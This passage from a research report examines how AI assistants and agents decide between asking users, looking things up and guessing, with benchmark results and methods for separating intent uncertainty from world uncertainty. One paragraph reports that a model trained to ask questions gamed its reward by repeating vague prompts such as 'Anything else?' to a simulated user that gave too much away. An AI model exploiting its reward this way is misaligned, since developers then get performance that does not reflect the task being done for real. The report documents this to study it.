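The developer still has to find the features. Lang and Forré show that a machine's features are good enough if a linear translation turns them into the person's features, both for what happened and for what the person believes happened. They note the resemblance to *sparse autoencoders*, which researchers use to break down a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. This led them to suggest using a large pretrained network, though this is untested.

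None of these methods specify what to do when nothing in the world matches what a person values. If a traveller asks for a lucky seat, the assistant can avoid row 13, but it can't look up which seats are lucky. It can ask what would make a seat lucky and treat the answer as a preference, without including luck in its own predictions.

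## What do language model assistants do when a request is unclear or a fact is missing?

Many ordinary requests leave an assistant to choose between asking the user, looking something up and guessing. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how they want their models to choose, and researchers have tested what models do in practice.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the current version of the company's Model Spec, from 29 October 2026, which groups its guidance under five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness to human intent includes understanding what matters to people, while honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and is unsure of. OpenAI therefore treats working out a request and admitting doubt about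 facts as separate duties.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old. Under the spec, a model that gets an ambiguous request should cover every reading if it can. It should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and check with the user when it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection. OpenAI also wants the model to consider how a user might respond to information they lack, without treating its prediction of the user's decision as one the user has made. Harsanyi's informed preferences called for the same restraint when the user didn't know about the stop in Madrid.

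In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also separated the two duties in its list of risks. Under "misaligned goals", a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files, and one remedy is to ask clarifying questions. Under "execution errors", the assistant understands the task but gives the wrong dose of a medicine, and the remedies include checking its reasoning and expressing uncertainty. The new list puts both under failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate, which seems right because asking about the user's goals would not correct a wrong dose.

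OpenAI leans towards having agents act when details are missing. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes agents that fill in those details while controlling side effects, for example by favouring reversible steps. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add a limit from September 2025 that allows an agent to act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including what it may spend. An agent asked for "a later flight" could therefore compare fares for both days without asking, but should hesitate before buying a ticket it can't cancel.

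*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's approach, which relies more on judgement than on rules. It says the model should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. The model should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and should express no more and no less confidence in its claims than it has.

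Anthropic also treats interpreting requests and being honest as separate duties. The first is part of being helpful and the second is part of being ethical, which generally takes priority if the two conflict. Even if a model correctly infers that the user wants to hear that the evening flight is direct, it should still mention the stop in Madrid.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI adds that following instructions and expressing well-judged uncertainty are among the behaviours that often need different training techniques and fail in different ways. A model could therefore be good at one and bad at the other.

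### Which replies people prefer

Developers' rules may not match what users like. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) had three people choose the best reply to each of 500 dialogues in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Indonesian. The dialogues varied in how much the assistant knew about a user's preference. In one example, a user says she prefers savoury food, so the preference is *established*. Later she mentions exploring local bakeries, which makes it *uncertain*. Finally she says she has come to enjoy something sweet, so the preference is *revised*.

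| Preferred reply | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the stated preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Switch to the new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People dislike needless questions. When the preference was established, they chose a reply that asked or checked only 4.4% of the time. When it was uncertain, they chose such a reply 55.4% of the time and one that offered options another 26.6%. The three leading replies are so close that their order could be due to chance, so this is evidence against acting on a doubtful preference, but hardly evidence that the assistant must always ask.

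The last column is more surprising. Even after the user had changed her mind, people chose replies that simply switched only about a quarter of the time, and chose replies that asked or checked 44.6% of the time. They may have thought one remark about sweet things was weak evidence of a lasting change.

The people choosing between replies were reading someone else's conversation, so the questions didn't interrupt them. A user in a hurry might be less patient. The study also varied only what information the assistant had about the user's wants, so it can't show which replies people prefer when the assistant lacks a fact about the world, such as whether a flight has seats.

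### What models do

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, and found that the models were poor at abstaining. Some of these questions have no known answer, some are underspecified, and others rest on a false premise or outdated information. Using a larger model helped little, and extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average.

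*AbstentionBench* puts unclear questions and unanswerable ones in separate categories, but its score records only whether the model abstained. If someone asks how long the flight takes without naming a destination, the useful reply is to ask where they are going, whereas nobody knows whether fog will close the airport in three weeks, and the useful reply is to say so. A model that said "nobody knows" in response to both questions would still count as abstaining both times.

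Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, tested coding agents on descriptions of real software problems with some details removed. A simulated user had the full description and could answer questions. The agents performed up to 74% better on the incomplete problems when they interacted with this user, but they struggled to tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones.

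Dey and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test that included newer models. They used language models to write 2,939 long conversations in which simulated users' preferences became uncertain or changed at planned moments. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, then continued the conversations. The researchers counted a reply as acceptable if its main strategy was one that people had favoured for that state of knowledge. In a separate test, the models chose from four replies, two of which were acceptable.

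| Average of eight models | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks an acceptable reply | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| Writes an acceptable reply | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Writes a reply that mainly acts on the stated preference | 83% | 59% | 52% |

GPT-5.4 did best, but only 62% of its replies were acceptable when the preference was uncertain and 68% when it was revised. All eight models most often acted on the remembered preference, except that after a revision, Opus 4.7 mainly asked in 36% of its replies and mainly acted on the preference in 34%. Errors were somewhat more common in Hindi and Indonesian than in the other three languages.

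The gap between picking and writing is partly an effect of the format, because guessing alone would pick an acceptable reply half the time. A model that recognised a good reply in 65% of cases and guessed in the rest would score about 82%, but 65% is still far above 36.9%. When the researchers told the models which strategy to use, the models used it on 95% of turns. So the models can write a good clarifying question, but usually don't.

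The researchers tried to change this with simple prompts that explained the strategies, showed examples or had the models reason about the state of the preference before replying. They also tried supplying an accurate history of the user's preferences. None of these consistently helped across models and languages.

Some of the low scores may be too harsh. When the preference was uncertain, 91% of replies acted on it to some extent, often while also asking a question or offering alternatives. For example, a reply that mostly describes two savoury restaurants but adds "or would you rather try that new bakery?" counts as acting on the old preference, though many users would be happy with it. A simulated user accepted 80% of GPT-5.4's replies, while only 73% had an acceptable main strategy. The assistants showed a strong tendency to act on remembered preferences, but the scores probably exaggerate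 how often this annoys users.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which did best, in March 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Newer models may ask more readily.

### Four kinds of mistake

An assistant can fail in different ways depending on which uncertainty it has and what it does about it.

| Mistake | Example | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a preference silently | A user who once liked savoury food has been exploring bakeries, and the assistant books a steakhouse | Ask, or offer both |
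| Asking the user for a fact that a tool could supply | An airline's agent asks a passenger for a ticket number that is in the booking system | Look it up |
| Looking up facts when only the user can settle the matter | The agent retrieves every available flight but never asks what "later" means | Ask which day |
| Hedging about facts when the request was unclear | Asked for "a later flight", the assistant suggests tomorrow's and warns that schedules can change | Ask which day |

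The airline examples in the second and third rows come from the runs that Li and colleagues described, and the other two examples are invented. Of these mistakes, Dey and colleagues measured the silent guess most directly. People sorted the models' faulty replies by type, and the most common fault under uncertainty was failing to ask, at 38.8%. After a revision, it was relying on an outdated preference, at 25.1%.

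Relying on an outdated preference can look like careful checking. When an assistant searches its memory and finds "prefers savoury food", that record may accurately reflect what the user said in March, but only she can say whether she still feels that way. This may be why giving the models an accurate history didn't reliably help.

Hedging about the wrong thing is the hardest of the four mistakes to notice, because the reply sounds cautious and everything in it may be true. A warning that schedules change is accurate, but it doesn't help a user who meant this evening, and a grader who rewards any expression of doubt will give the reply credit for it. To find the mistake, the grader has to check whether the reply expresses the doubt that matters.

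Correcting one mistake can make another more common. If developers reward every clarifying question, an assistant will guess less, but it may also start asking passengers for facts it could look up, such as their ticket numbers. An assistant rewarded for every search may read the whole timetable before it learns which day the passenger wants to travel. It needs to take each question to the person or source that can answer it, and some researchers train agents to choose between asking the user and looking things up.

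### When is a question worth the interruption?

An assistant that asks about every detail takes up the user's time and attention and leaves them doing much of the work. An assistant can often avoid this by choosing the most likely interpretation of the request, telling the user it has done so, and making the choice easy to undo.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to put lunch with Ana in the calendar, and the assistant is 80% sure that lunch means one o'clock. Let p be the chance that its guess is wrong, m the chance that the user overlooks the stated assumption, k the burden of correcting it and L the loss if nobody does. If c is the burden of answering a question, acting is better than asking when:

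p · [(1 − m) · k + m · L] < c

Suppose a question takes one minute of the user's time, a correction takes two, and turning up at the wrong hour wastes thirty. If the user overlooks one stated assumption in twenty (m = 0.05), acting has an expected burden of 0.2 × (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30) = 0.68 minutes. That is less than the minute a question takes, so the assistant should go ahead. If the user overlooks one in five, the burden rises to 1.52 minutes and the assistant should ask. If the assistant guesses without saying something like "I've put it down for one o'clock", the user has nothing to notice, so m is 1, the burden is 6 minutes, and asking is again better.

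If the ticket can't be refunded, k is nearly as large as L, so the assistant should ask even if it is fairly confident and the user reads every word.

Stating an assumption also works better for what the user wants than for facts. A user can tell at once whether "I've assumed you mean this evening" is right, but may have to look up whether "I've assumed the restaurant opens on Mondays" is, when the assistant could have checked. If the assistant can't find out, it should say so, because the user may want to ring the restaurant or choose another.

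An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, apply similar reasoning to assistants that act without being asked, such as one that controls a home's lights and blinds. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. They point out that an assistant can have very different reasons for giving an action the same probability of pleasing the user. If it has watched this user often and knows that their choices vary, more questions may teach it little, so it could take the reversible action most likely to please them. If the probability comes mostly from other people's habits, asking this user is much more useful.

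What an assistant doesn't know should also determine what it asks. If it doesn't know the user's general preference, it can ask, "Do you usually want the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches your desk?" If it already knows that preference, it may need only a fact about the present, such as "Are you working on the screen right now?" If a sensor has briefly become unreliable, waiting for another reading may be better than asking anything.

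An and colleagues also suggest letting users set a limit on questions, postpone them, or mark times when the assistant shouldn't interrupt. Some users have no fixed preference to discover. If someone sometimes wants the blinds open and sometimes closed, for reasons the assistant can't observe, asking every afternoon won't make their choice predictable. The assistant could alternate, or ask only when the choice has serious consequences.

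## How can an agent compute and train two separate uncertainty estimates?

An agent can send a doubt to the right source only if it can tell how much of the doubt concerns the user and how much concerns the world. One way to estimate this is to assume a reading of the request, see how unsure the agent still is about its next action, and repeat this with other readings. At each step of a task, the agent:

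1. samples several readings of the request, such as "I want to fly this evening" and "I want to fly tomorrow";
2. works out the probability p_k(a) of each possible next action a under each reading k;
3. averages these probabilities over the readings to get p̄(a);
4. splits the entropy of p̄ into two parts.

With K readings, the split is:

H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k)] + (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k)

The final term is the average entropy within a reading. It measures how unsure the agent would still be if it knew what the user meant, so it serves as an estimate of world uncertainty. The part in brackets estimates intent uncertainty by measuring how much the probabilities of actions differ between readings. It is zero when every reading gives the same probabilities.

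Suppose the two readings of "move me to a later flight" are equally likely. If the agent knows that both flights have seats, each reading settles the next action, which is to hold a seat on one flight or the other. But suppose the agent must first open either a change form or a refund form, and the right form depends on ticket rules it hasn't read. Then it is evenly split between the forms whichever day the user means. The table also includes a mixed case:

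| Case | Action probabilities for "this evening" | Action probabilities for "tomorrow" | Total entropy | Between readings | Within a reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading settles the action | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| The ticket rules are unknown | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Each reading favours one action | 90%, 10% | 10%, 90% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |

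The total uncertainty is the same in every row, but the agent should ask the user what they meant when each interpretation of the request determines the action, and read the ticket rules when it doesn't know them.

### Varying the question instead of the model

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for answering questions. It adapts *deep ensembles*, which consist of several networks trained on the same data, like the ensembles of reward models. Disagreement between the networks suggests missing knowledge, while the average entropy within each network reflects noise in the data.

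Training several large language models this way is very expensive, so Hou and colleagues keep one model and vary its input. For "Who is the president of this country?", a language model writes clarifications such as "This country refers to the US", and the main model answers the question with each one added. The two terms swap meanings. Disagreement between the answers now indicates an ambiguous question, and the entropy left within each clarified question indicates the model's lack of knowledge.

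This interpretation assumes that ambiguity is the only source of uncertainty that more knowledge can't remove. It fails for a clear question about a fair coin toss, where one bit of entropy remains no matter how much information is available about the coin.

Hou and colleagues tested whether disagreement identifies ambiguous inputs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen ambiguous input higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so random guessing gets 50%.

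| Score used to detect ambiguity | Ambiguous questions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 54.9% | 66.0% |
| Disagreement, with clarifications written by a model | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| Disagreement, with the correct clarifications | 89.8% | 96.7% |

Splitting the entropy helped considerably. Most of the remaining error came from poor clarifications, at least with the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models used here.

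### Choosing between the user and the world

Li and colleagues apply the split to an agent's actions in a system called PROUR. Most of the 19,022 customer-service steps they had coded concerned uncertainty about the world. The largest groups were identifying the right customer, order or reservation (6,438 steps) and looking up its current state (3,880). In 645 steps, the agent asked the user for something it could have looked up.

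At each step, a language model proposes five readings of the user's goal, each without seeing the others. For each reading, it suggests four next actions, written as tool calls. The system pools the valid suggestions, and the model scores every action under every reading. This takes 30 model calls. If the disagreement between readings exceeds 0.25, the agent asks the user. Otherwise, if the average entropy within a reading exceeds 0.20, it gathers more information about the world. If neither threshold is exceeded, it acts.

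The agent considers asking first because what it should look up can depend on what the user wants. Asking first makes sense when "later" is unclear, but no fixed order suits every task. In the flight example, checking the seats first was better if a question was much more burdensome than a lookup.

Li and colleagues set the thresholds by labelling 240 steps from shop conversations as calling for a question, a check or neither, then choosing the pair of thresholds that best reproduced the labels. On 240 steps from airline conversations, the system achieved a macro-F1 score of 74%, compared with 54% for a model prompted to choose directly. Macro-F1 gives the three options equal weight and penalises both missed and mistaken choices. The best thresholds depend on the model. For GLM-4-32B, they were 0.20 and 0.08, and using them instead of the original pair raised task success from 33.26% to 37.00%.

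Once the system has chosen a source, a small 1.7-billion-parameter model writes the query. Training rewards this model when the reply makes a known target more predictable. The target is the user's true goal for a question to the user, and the next action in a reference solution for a check. Replies to checks come from a *verifier*, a model that can read records and policies but can't change anything.

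Li and colleagues trained the query writer on 500 shop conversations and tested the system on 115 other shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Method | Average success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.40% | 28.90 |
| Checking only | 22.85% | 30.70 |
| Best earlier method, Ask-before-Plan | 23.60% | 23.50 |
| Asking only | 25.15% | 23.20 |
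| Prompted model chooses the source | 25.75% | 23.39 |
| PROUR | 28.17% | 21.33 |

PROUR had the highest average success rate and took the fewest steps, but some of the margins are small. In each run, a single airline task changes the average by a full point, and the checking-only version beat PROUR on the airline tasks, 30.00% to 29.33%. The prompted version used the same query writer as PROUR, so the fairest measure of what the entropy split adds is the gap between the prompted version's 25.75% and PROUR's 28.17%.

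Asking alone did better than checking alone, even though nine in ten of the coded steps were about the world. This may be because the agent could already look things up without help. A wrong guess about what the user wants can also ruin a task in which every other step is right, so how often each kind of step occurs doesn't show how much it matters.

The system helped stronger agents even more:

| Agent | Alone | With PROUR's routing and an untrained query writer | With PROUR |
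|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.40% | 24.05% | 28.17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.19% | 38.65% | 40.25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.12% | 46.90% | 48.20% |

Most of the improvement came without training the query writer. Training it added another 4.1 points with the weakest agent but only 1.3 with the strongest. On τ³-bench, a later benchmark that adds telecom tasks, the unchanged system scored 29.00%, compared with 16.98% for the agent alone and 27.23% for the best earlier method.

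The estimates are slow to compute, with an average conversation taking nearly 12 minutes. Limiting the system to 16 estimates per conversation cut this to about nine minutes, and success was slightly higher, at 29.42%. Estimating only at every fourth step reduced success to 23.00%. Matsnev avoids the sampling by prompting the agent for the two scores.

### Rewarding questions for what they reveal

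The query writer's reward extends one from Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, who trained a model to ask users questions. Let G be the user's true goal, written as a text of L tokens (words or parts of words). If x is the conversation so far, Q the question and A the answer, the reward is:

R = (1/L) · [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

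In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones, using a particular gift card. Asking about the payment method reveals the gift card and raises the average log-probability of the goal's tokens from −3.265 to −2.615, for a reward of 0.65. This makes each token about 1.9 times as likely on average. Asking the customer to confirm the grey sneakers reveals nothing new and scores −0.05. Staying silent scores 0, so the model learns to ask only when it expects the answer to help.

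Across five agents, the trained question writer raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger untrained model asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success, to 23.0%. Rewarding questions that another language model judged good also lowered success with Qwen3-8B as the agent, from 15.4% with no questions to 13.2%.

Deng and colleagues also tested this agent with a simulated user who explained exactly what they wanted at the start. The agent completed 18.0% of tasks, compared with 17.8% when it used the trained question writer, so most of its failures had a cause other than not knowing what the user wanted. Li and colleagues raised the same agent's completion rate to 28.17% in a similar set-up by adding checks, which suggests that missing facts were part of the problem.

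A model can exploit this reward if the simulated user is too helpful. In early experiments, the simulated user responded to vague questions such as "Anything else?" by revealing the next part of the goal, so the model learned to repeat them. Deng and colleagues then trained with a stricter simulated user that replied "No, that's all." Computing the reward also requires the true goal, which a simulation can provide but real users seldom write down.

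In both systems, the reward is calculated from probabilities supplied by the model that is learning to ask, so the reward for a given question can change during training. Li and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that a question counts as useful only if it helps the model that asked it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) warn in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that such a reward can drift, and calculate theirs with a separate model that doesn't change. They also add 0.3 to the reward when the model asks for clarification of an ambiguous question, and subtract 0.3 when it fails to do so or asks for clarification of a clear question.

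Their 7-billion-parameter model learned to ask for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions about financial tables, but also did so on 26% of clear ones. Only about 16% of the questions in that dataset are ambiguous. If the test questions had the same mix, roughly three in five of the model's clarification requests were about clear questions.

### Looking for gaps in a tool call

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) estimates uncertainty from what an agent's tools require. Each tool's definition lists the details it needs and the values it accepts. Suppose a user has two contacts called Alex, only one with a work number, and says "call Alex from work". The paper's system, SAGE-Agent, can work out whom to call without asking.

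SAGE-Agent gives a complete tool call a certainty of 1. For each missing detail with n possible values, it divides the certainty by n. If a booking still needs a day (two options) and a cabin (three options), its certainty is 1/6. Learning the day would raise this to 1/3 and learning the cabin would raise it to 1/2, so the agent would ask about the cabin first. A penalty discourages it from asking about the same detail twice.

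This is a value-of-information calculation in which a call is worth 1 if every detail is right and 0 otherwise. A mistake in any detail therefore counts the same, even though the user may care much more about the day than the cabin.

On ambiguous requests in Suri and colleagues' own benchmark, with GPT-4o as the underlying model, SAGE-Agent got 59.7% of tool calls right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best alternative got 55.7% right and asked 2.56 questions. Suri and colleagues also used certainty in training, giving correct tool calls more reward when certainty was high and questions more reward when it was low. This raised a small model's accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% at choosing whether to call a tool, ask a question, answer directly or decline. The same training without the certainty weighting raised it to 55.0%.

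Suri and colleagues describe the method as "cleanly separating" what the user wants from what the model predicts. It doesn't rely on a model's word probabilities, but a language model still fills in the details it treats as known. If the model confidently interprets "later" as this evening, the day no longer counts as missing. SAGE-Agent also doesn't distinguish missing details about what the user wants from missing facts. A missing reservation number lowers its certainty just as a missing day does, and in both cases it can only ask the user. This may be why it scored only 21.13% in Li and colleagues' tests, where records held most of the missing information.

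### When the readings miss something

Disagreement between readings reveals an ambiguity only if the sample includes the relevant readings. If all five sampled readings are "this evening", the agent sees no reason to ask. If the model proposes "tomorrow" one time in ten, a sample of five will omit it 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, found that recent models often leave out interpretations they could handle. They tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on database requests that didn't specify how to do a calculation. One request was for films' "average rental price per day". If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six, the average of their daily prices is $2.00, but the average price divided by the average rental period is $1.50. All four models averaged the daily prices, and only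 Sonnet also gave the alternative.

Across 204 tests, the models returned both readings in only 15–58% of the cases where they could compute both, even though the prompt asked for alternatives. Results improved when a system first decided whether the request left a choice open and then answered each reading separately. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) instead trains a second model to add the readings that the first one missed.

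A reading can also be too vague. If every sampled reading is "I want a later flight", the agent will be unsure between the two days within each reading, and the method will count this uncertainty about the user as uncertainty about the world. The agent may then search all the flights and never ask which day the user means.

Some ambiguities are in the records rather than the request. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched that name. If the search returned only one match and gave no sign of another, the newest Claude and GPT models tested acted on it in 93–100% of runs. If the search also reported that there were two matches, these models always looked at the other record and never acted on the one they had seen first.

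If the search doesn't return the second reservation, every reading of the request leads to the same action, so both uncertainty estimates could be near zero even though the agent has an even chance of cancelling the wrong flight. Zhao and colleagues recommend using a read-only lookup to check any claim the action relies on, and asking the user if no lookup can settle it. The agent also needs to update its estimates after each lookup, because finding a second reservation resolves uncertainty about the world but creates uncertainty about which one to cancel, which only the user can resolve.

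### What the leftover entropy means

High entropy within a reading doesn't always mean that a fact is missing. The agent may be split between opening the reservation first and searching for flights first when either order would work, so there is nothing to check. It may also have all the facts but be bad at the task. Li and colleagues' world-side total includes 1,751 steps where the agent's arithmetic needed checking. A verifier can redo the sum, but the problem in those steps is the agent's skill rather than a missing fact.

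Sometimes only the user can supply a missing fact. For example, an agent may need an email address to find an account, whatever the user wants done with the account. Uncertainty about the address is then the same under every interpretation of the request, so the system will search the records when it should ask the user. The 74% score for choosing a source doesn't reveal this problem, because the labelling rules classify a missing email address as uncertainty about the world.

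Gaps in the model's knowledge can also distort how much its answers differ between readings, as Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations*. For example, "When did the series The Office end?" could refer to the British or the American version. A model that knows only the American date may give it for both, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also give different answers to two wordings of the same reading, which creates disagreement where there is no ambiguity.

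Nahum and colleagues therefore group readings that mean the same thing and calculate the entropy over the groups, ignoring the answers. On three benchmarks, this detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 63.3%, compared with 60.9% for methods that use answers, and generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens. Both scores are much closer to guessing (50%) than to perfect detection (100%).

An agent still benefits from comparing actions. If both readings of "later" begin with opening the same reservation, the agent can open it before asking anything. With a method based only on the readings, the agent would have to ask first.

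Even an accurate split measures how unsure the agent is but not how much a mistake would matter, so Dong and colleagues use the value of information instead to decide when the agent should ask. A developer could combine the two approaches by keeping the sampled readings and estimating how well each action would serve the user under each one. Those estimates would have to use the same scale for every reading, as the two columns of the flight table did.

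## How can the two estimates be tested?

An agent can report separate numbers for intent uncertainty and world uncertainty even when both measure the same thing. A tester can check for this by changing one source of uncertainty at a time. Making the request less clear should raise only the intent estimate, and hiding a fact from the agent should raise only the world estimate.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues argue in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) that a test must check two properties. They call an estimate *consistent* if it changes with its own source of uncertainty and *orthogonal* if it does not change with the other source. An agent that reported its total uncertainty for both estimates would pass a test of consistency alone, because the total rises whichever source the tester increases.

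### A crossed test

In a crossed test, the agent gets four versions of each task, combining a clear or unclear request with a relevant fact that is either available or missing. For the travel assistant, the clear request is "move me to this evening's flight" and the unclear one is "move me to a later flight". The booking system either shows the evening flight's free seats or returns an error. The agent gives two estimates from 0 to 1. The intent estimate concerns which day the user means, and the world estimate concerns whether the evening flight has seats.

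The scores in the next two tables are invented. This agent passes:

| Request | Seat information | Intent estimate | World estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Available | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unclear | Available | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Clear | Missing | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Unclear | Missing | 0.80 | 0.75 |

This one merges the two kinds of uncertainty:

| Request | Seat information | Intent estimate | World estimate |
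|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Available | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unclear | Available | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Clear | Missing | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Unclear | Missing | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A simple measure of *leakage* compares how strongly an estimate responds to each source:

Intent leakage = |average change when the fact goes missing| / |average change when the request becomes unclear|

World leakage is the average change in the world estimate when the user's intent varies, divided by its average change when the world varies. A leakage of 0 is ideal, and at 1 an estimate responds as strongly to the wrong source as to its own. The first agent's leakages are 0.04 for intent and 0.08 for the world. The second agent's are both 0.75, because each estimate moves by 0.4 on average for its own source and by 0.3 for the other. If the second agent acts on any estimate above 0.4, it will ask which day the user meant even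 when the user has named the flight, and it will look up seats it can already see. If an agent reports a single score as both estimates, its two leakages are reciprocals, so at least one is 1 or more.

The ratio means little if an estimate barely changes when its own source of uncertainty changes, so the tester should report the size of that change too. Running each version several times also helps, because a language model can give different scores for the same version.

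A change in one estimate can sometimes justify a change in the other. For example, discovering the stop in Madrid can make the assistant less sure what the user wants. The tester should therefore hide only facts that have no bearing on the user's wishes. The estimate of uncertainty about the world should also address a fixed question, such as whether the evening flight has seats. If it covers whatever the assistant might need to know, an unclear request can rightly raise it, because the assistant can't tell which flight to look up.

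### Do correlated estimates show that the split has failed?

The line between intent and world uncertainty doesn't depend on whether the agent can ask questions, because what a user means by "later" is a question about the user whether or not the agent asks it. This distinction therefore avoids one of the two reasons Kirchhof and colleagues give for doubting that uncertainty divides neatly, which is that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down once a chatbot can ask questions.

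The other reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that estimates meant to measure different things have reported rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 in image classifiers. A rank correlation of 1 means that two scores put all the images in the same order.

These figures come from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which reports correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 for twelve methods on the ImageNet image collection. The methods split entropy much as the agents in the previous section did. Some correlation is unavoidable, because images that people find hard to label are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45. When they paired an ordinary classifier with a separate detector of unfamiliar images, the correlation was only 0.15. That suggests building a specialised estimator for each source of uncertainty,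 although this detector had trained on the same kind of image corruption that the test used.

De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation alone can't show that a split has failed. Suppose 45% of an agent's tasks have both an unclear request and a missing fact, 45% have neither, 5% have only an unclear request, and 5% have only a missing fact. Perfect yes-or-no estimates would then have a correlation of 0.8. A crossed test avoids this difficulty by making all four versions equally common, so that the two sources are unrelated. In the invented tables, the estimates have a correlation of 0.12 for the agent that passes and 0.96 for the one that merges them.

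De Jong and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on classifiers. They varied the amount of training data, which should affect only epistemic uncertainty, and the share of shuffled training labels, which should affect only aleatoric uncertainty. Most estimates responded to the change they were meant to track, but no method fully separated the two. On ImageNet, the best method's epistemic estimate hardly responded to shuffled labels, with a correlation of 0.015, while its aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.947 with the effect of changing the amount of data. Leakage can therefore occur in one direction without the other, which is a reason to report a separate figure for each direction.

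They also found worse separation when they fine-tuned a pretrained classifier than when they trained one from scratch. Their error score, which is 0 for perfect separation, rose from 0.332 to 0.545. Language model agents are also built on pretrained models, so the same may be true of them, though this evidence is indirect. The error score relies on correlations, which ignore the size of a leak. An estimate that drifts steadily from 0.10 to 0.11 scores as badly as one that climbs from 0.10 to 0.90. The leakage ratio distinguishes the two.

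### What happens with language models?

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) report in *The Illusion of Certainty* that measures of uncertainty in language models often fail on ambiguous questions, by which they mean questions with several correct answers. They exclude unclear questions that a clarification would settle. One of their questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers.

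The researchers tested whether the measures were higher when a model's answers were further from a reference distribution, which they estimated from how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. On this test, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The entropy of a model's answers scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on trivia questions with one correct answer, but 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.57 to 0.67 on two sets of questions with several correct answers.

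Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the answer probabilities can distinguish a model that knows several right answers from one that is guessing. When asked to name one thing a fire needs, a model may divide its answers evenly between heat, fuel and oxygen because it knows that all three are right. If it divides them evenly between three birthplaces for the actor Judi Dench, it is guessing, but the probabilities are the same. A tester has to change something else to tell the two cases apart, just as the reason a traveller had been flying direct became clear only when the timetable changed. A crossed test should also keep the number of acceptable answers fixed, because if two evening flights would suit the user equally well, the agent may waver between them even when it is sure about both the user and the seats.

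The closest existing work to a crossed test is *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which contains 539 questions, each in three versions. One version has a single correct answer, another has several, and the third lacks a detail needed to answer it. For example, a question about a language spoken in the Jammu region of India becomes one about a language spoken in "that region". *Why Don't You Know?* tests 16 measures of uncertainty on five models.

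Unclear questions got lower uncertainty scores than clear questions that the models answered wrongly. The models tended to pick one reading of an unclear question and answer it consistently, which kept their uncertainty scores low. Adding unclear questions made all 16 measures worse, on average, at identifying bad answers. The score of the measure that did best on clear questions fell from 0.644 to 0.427, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

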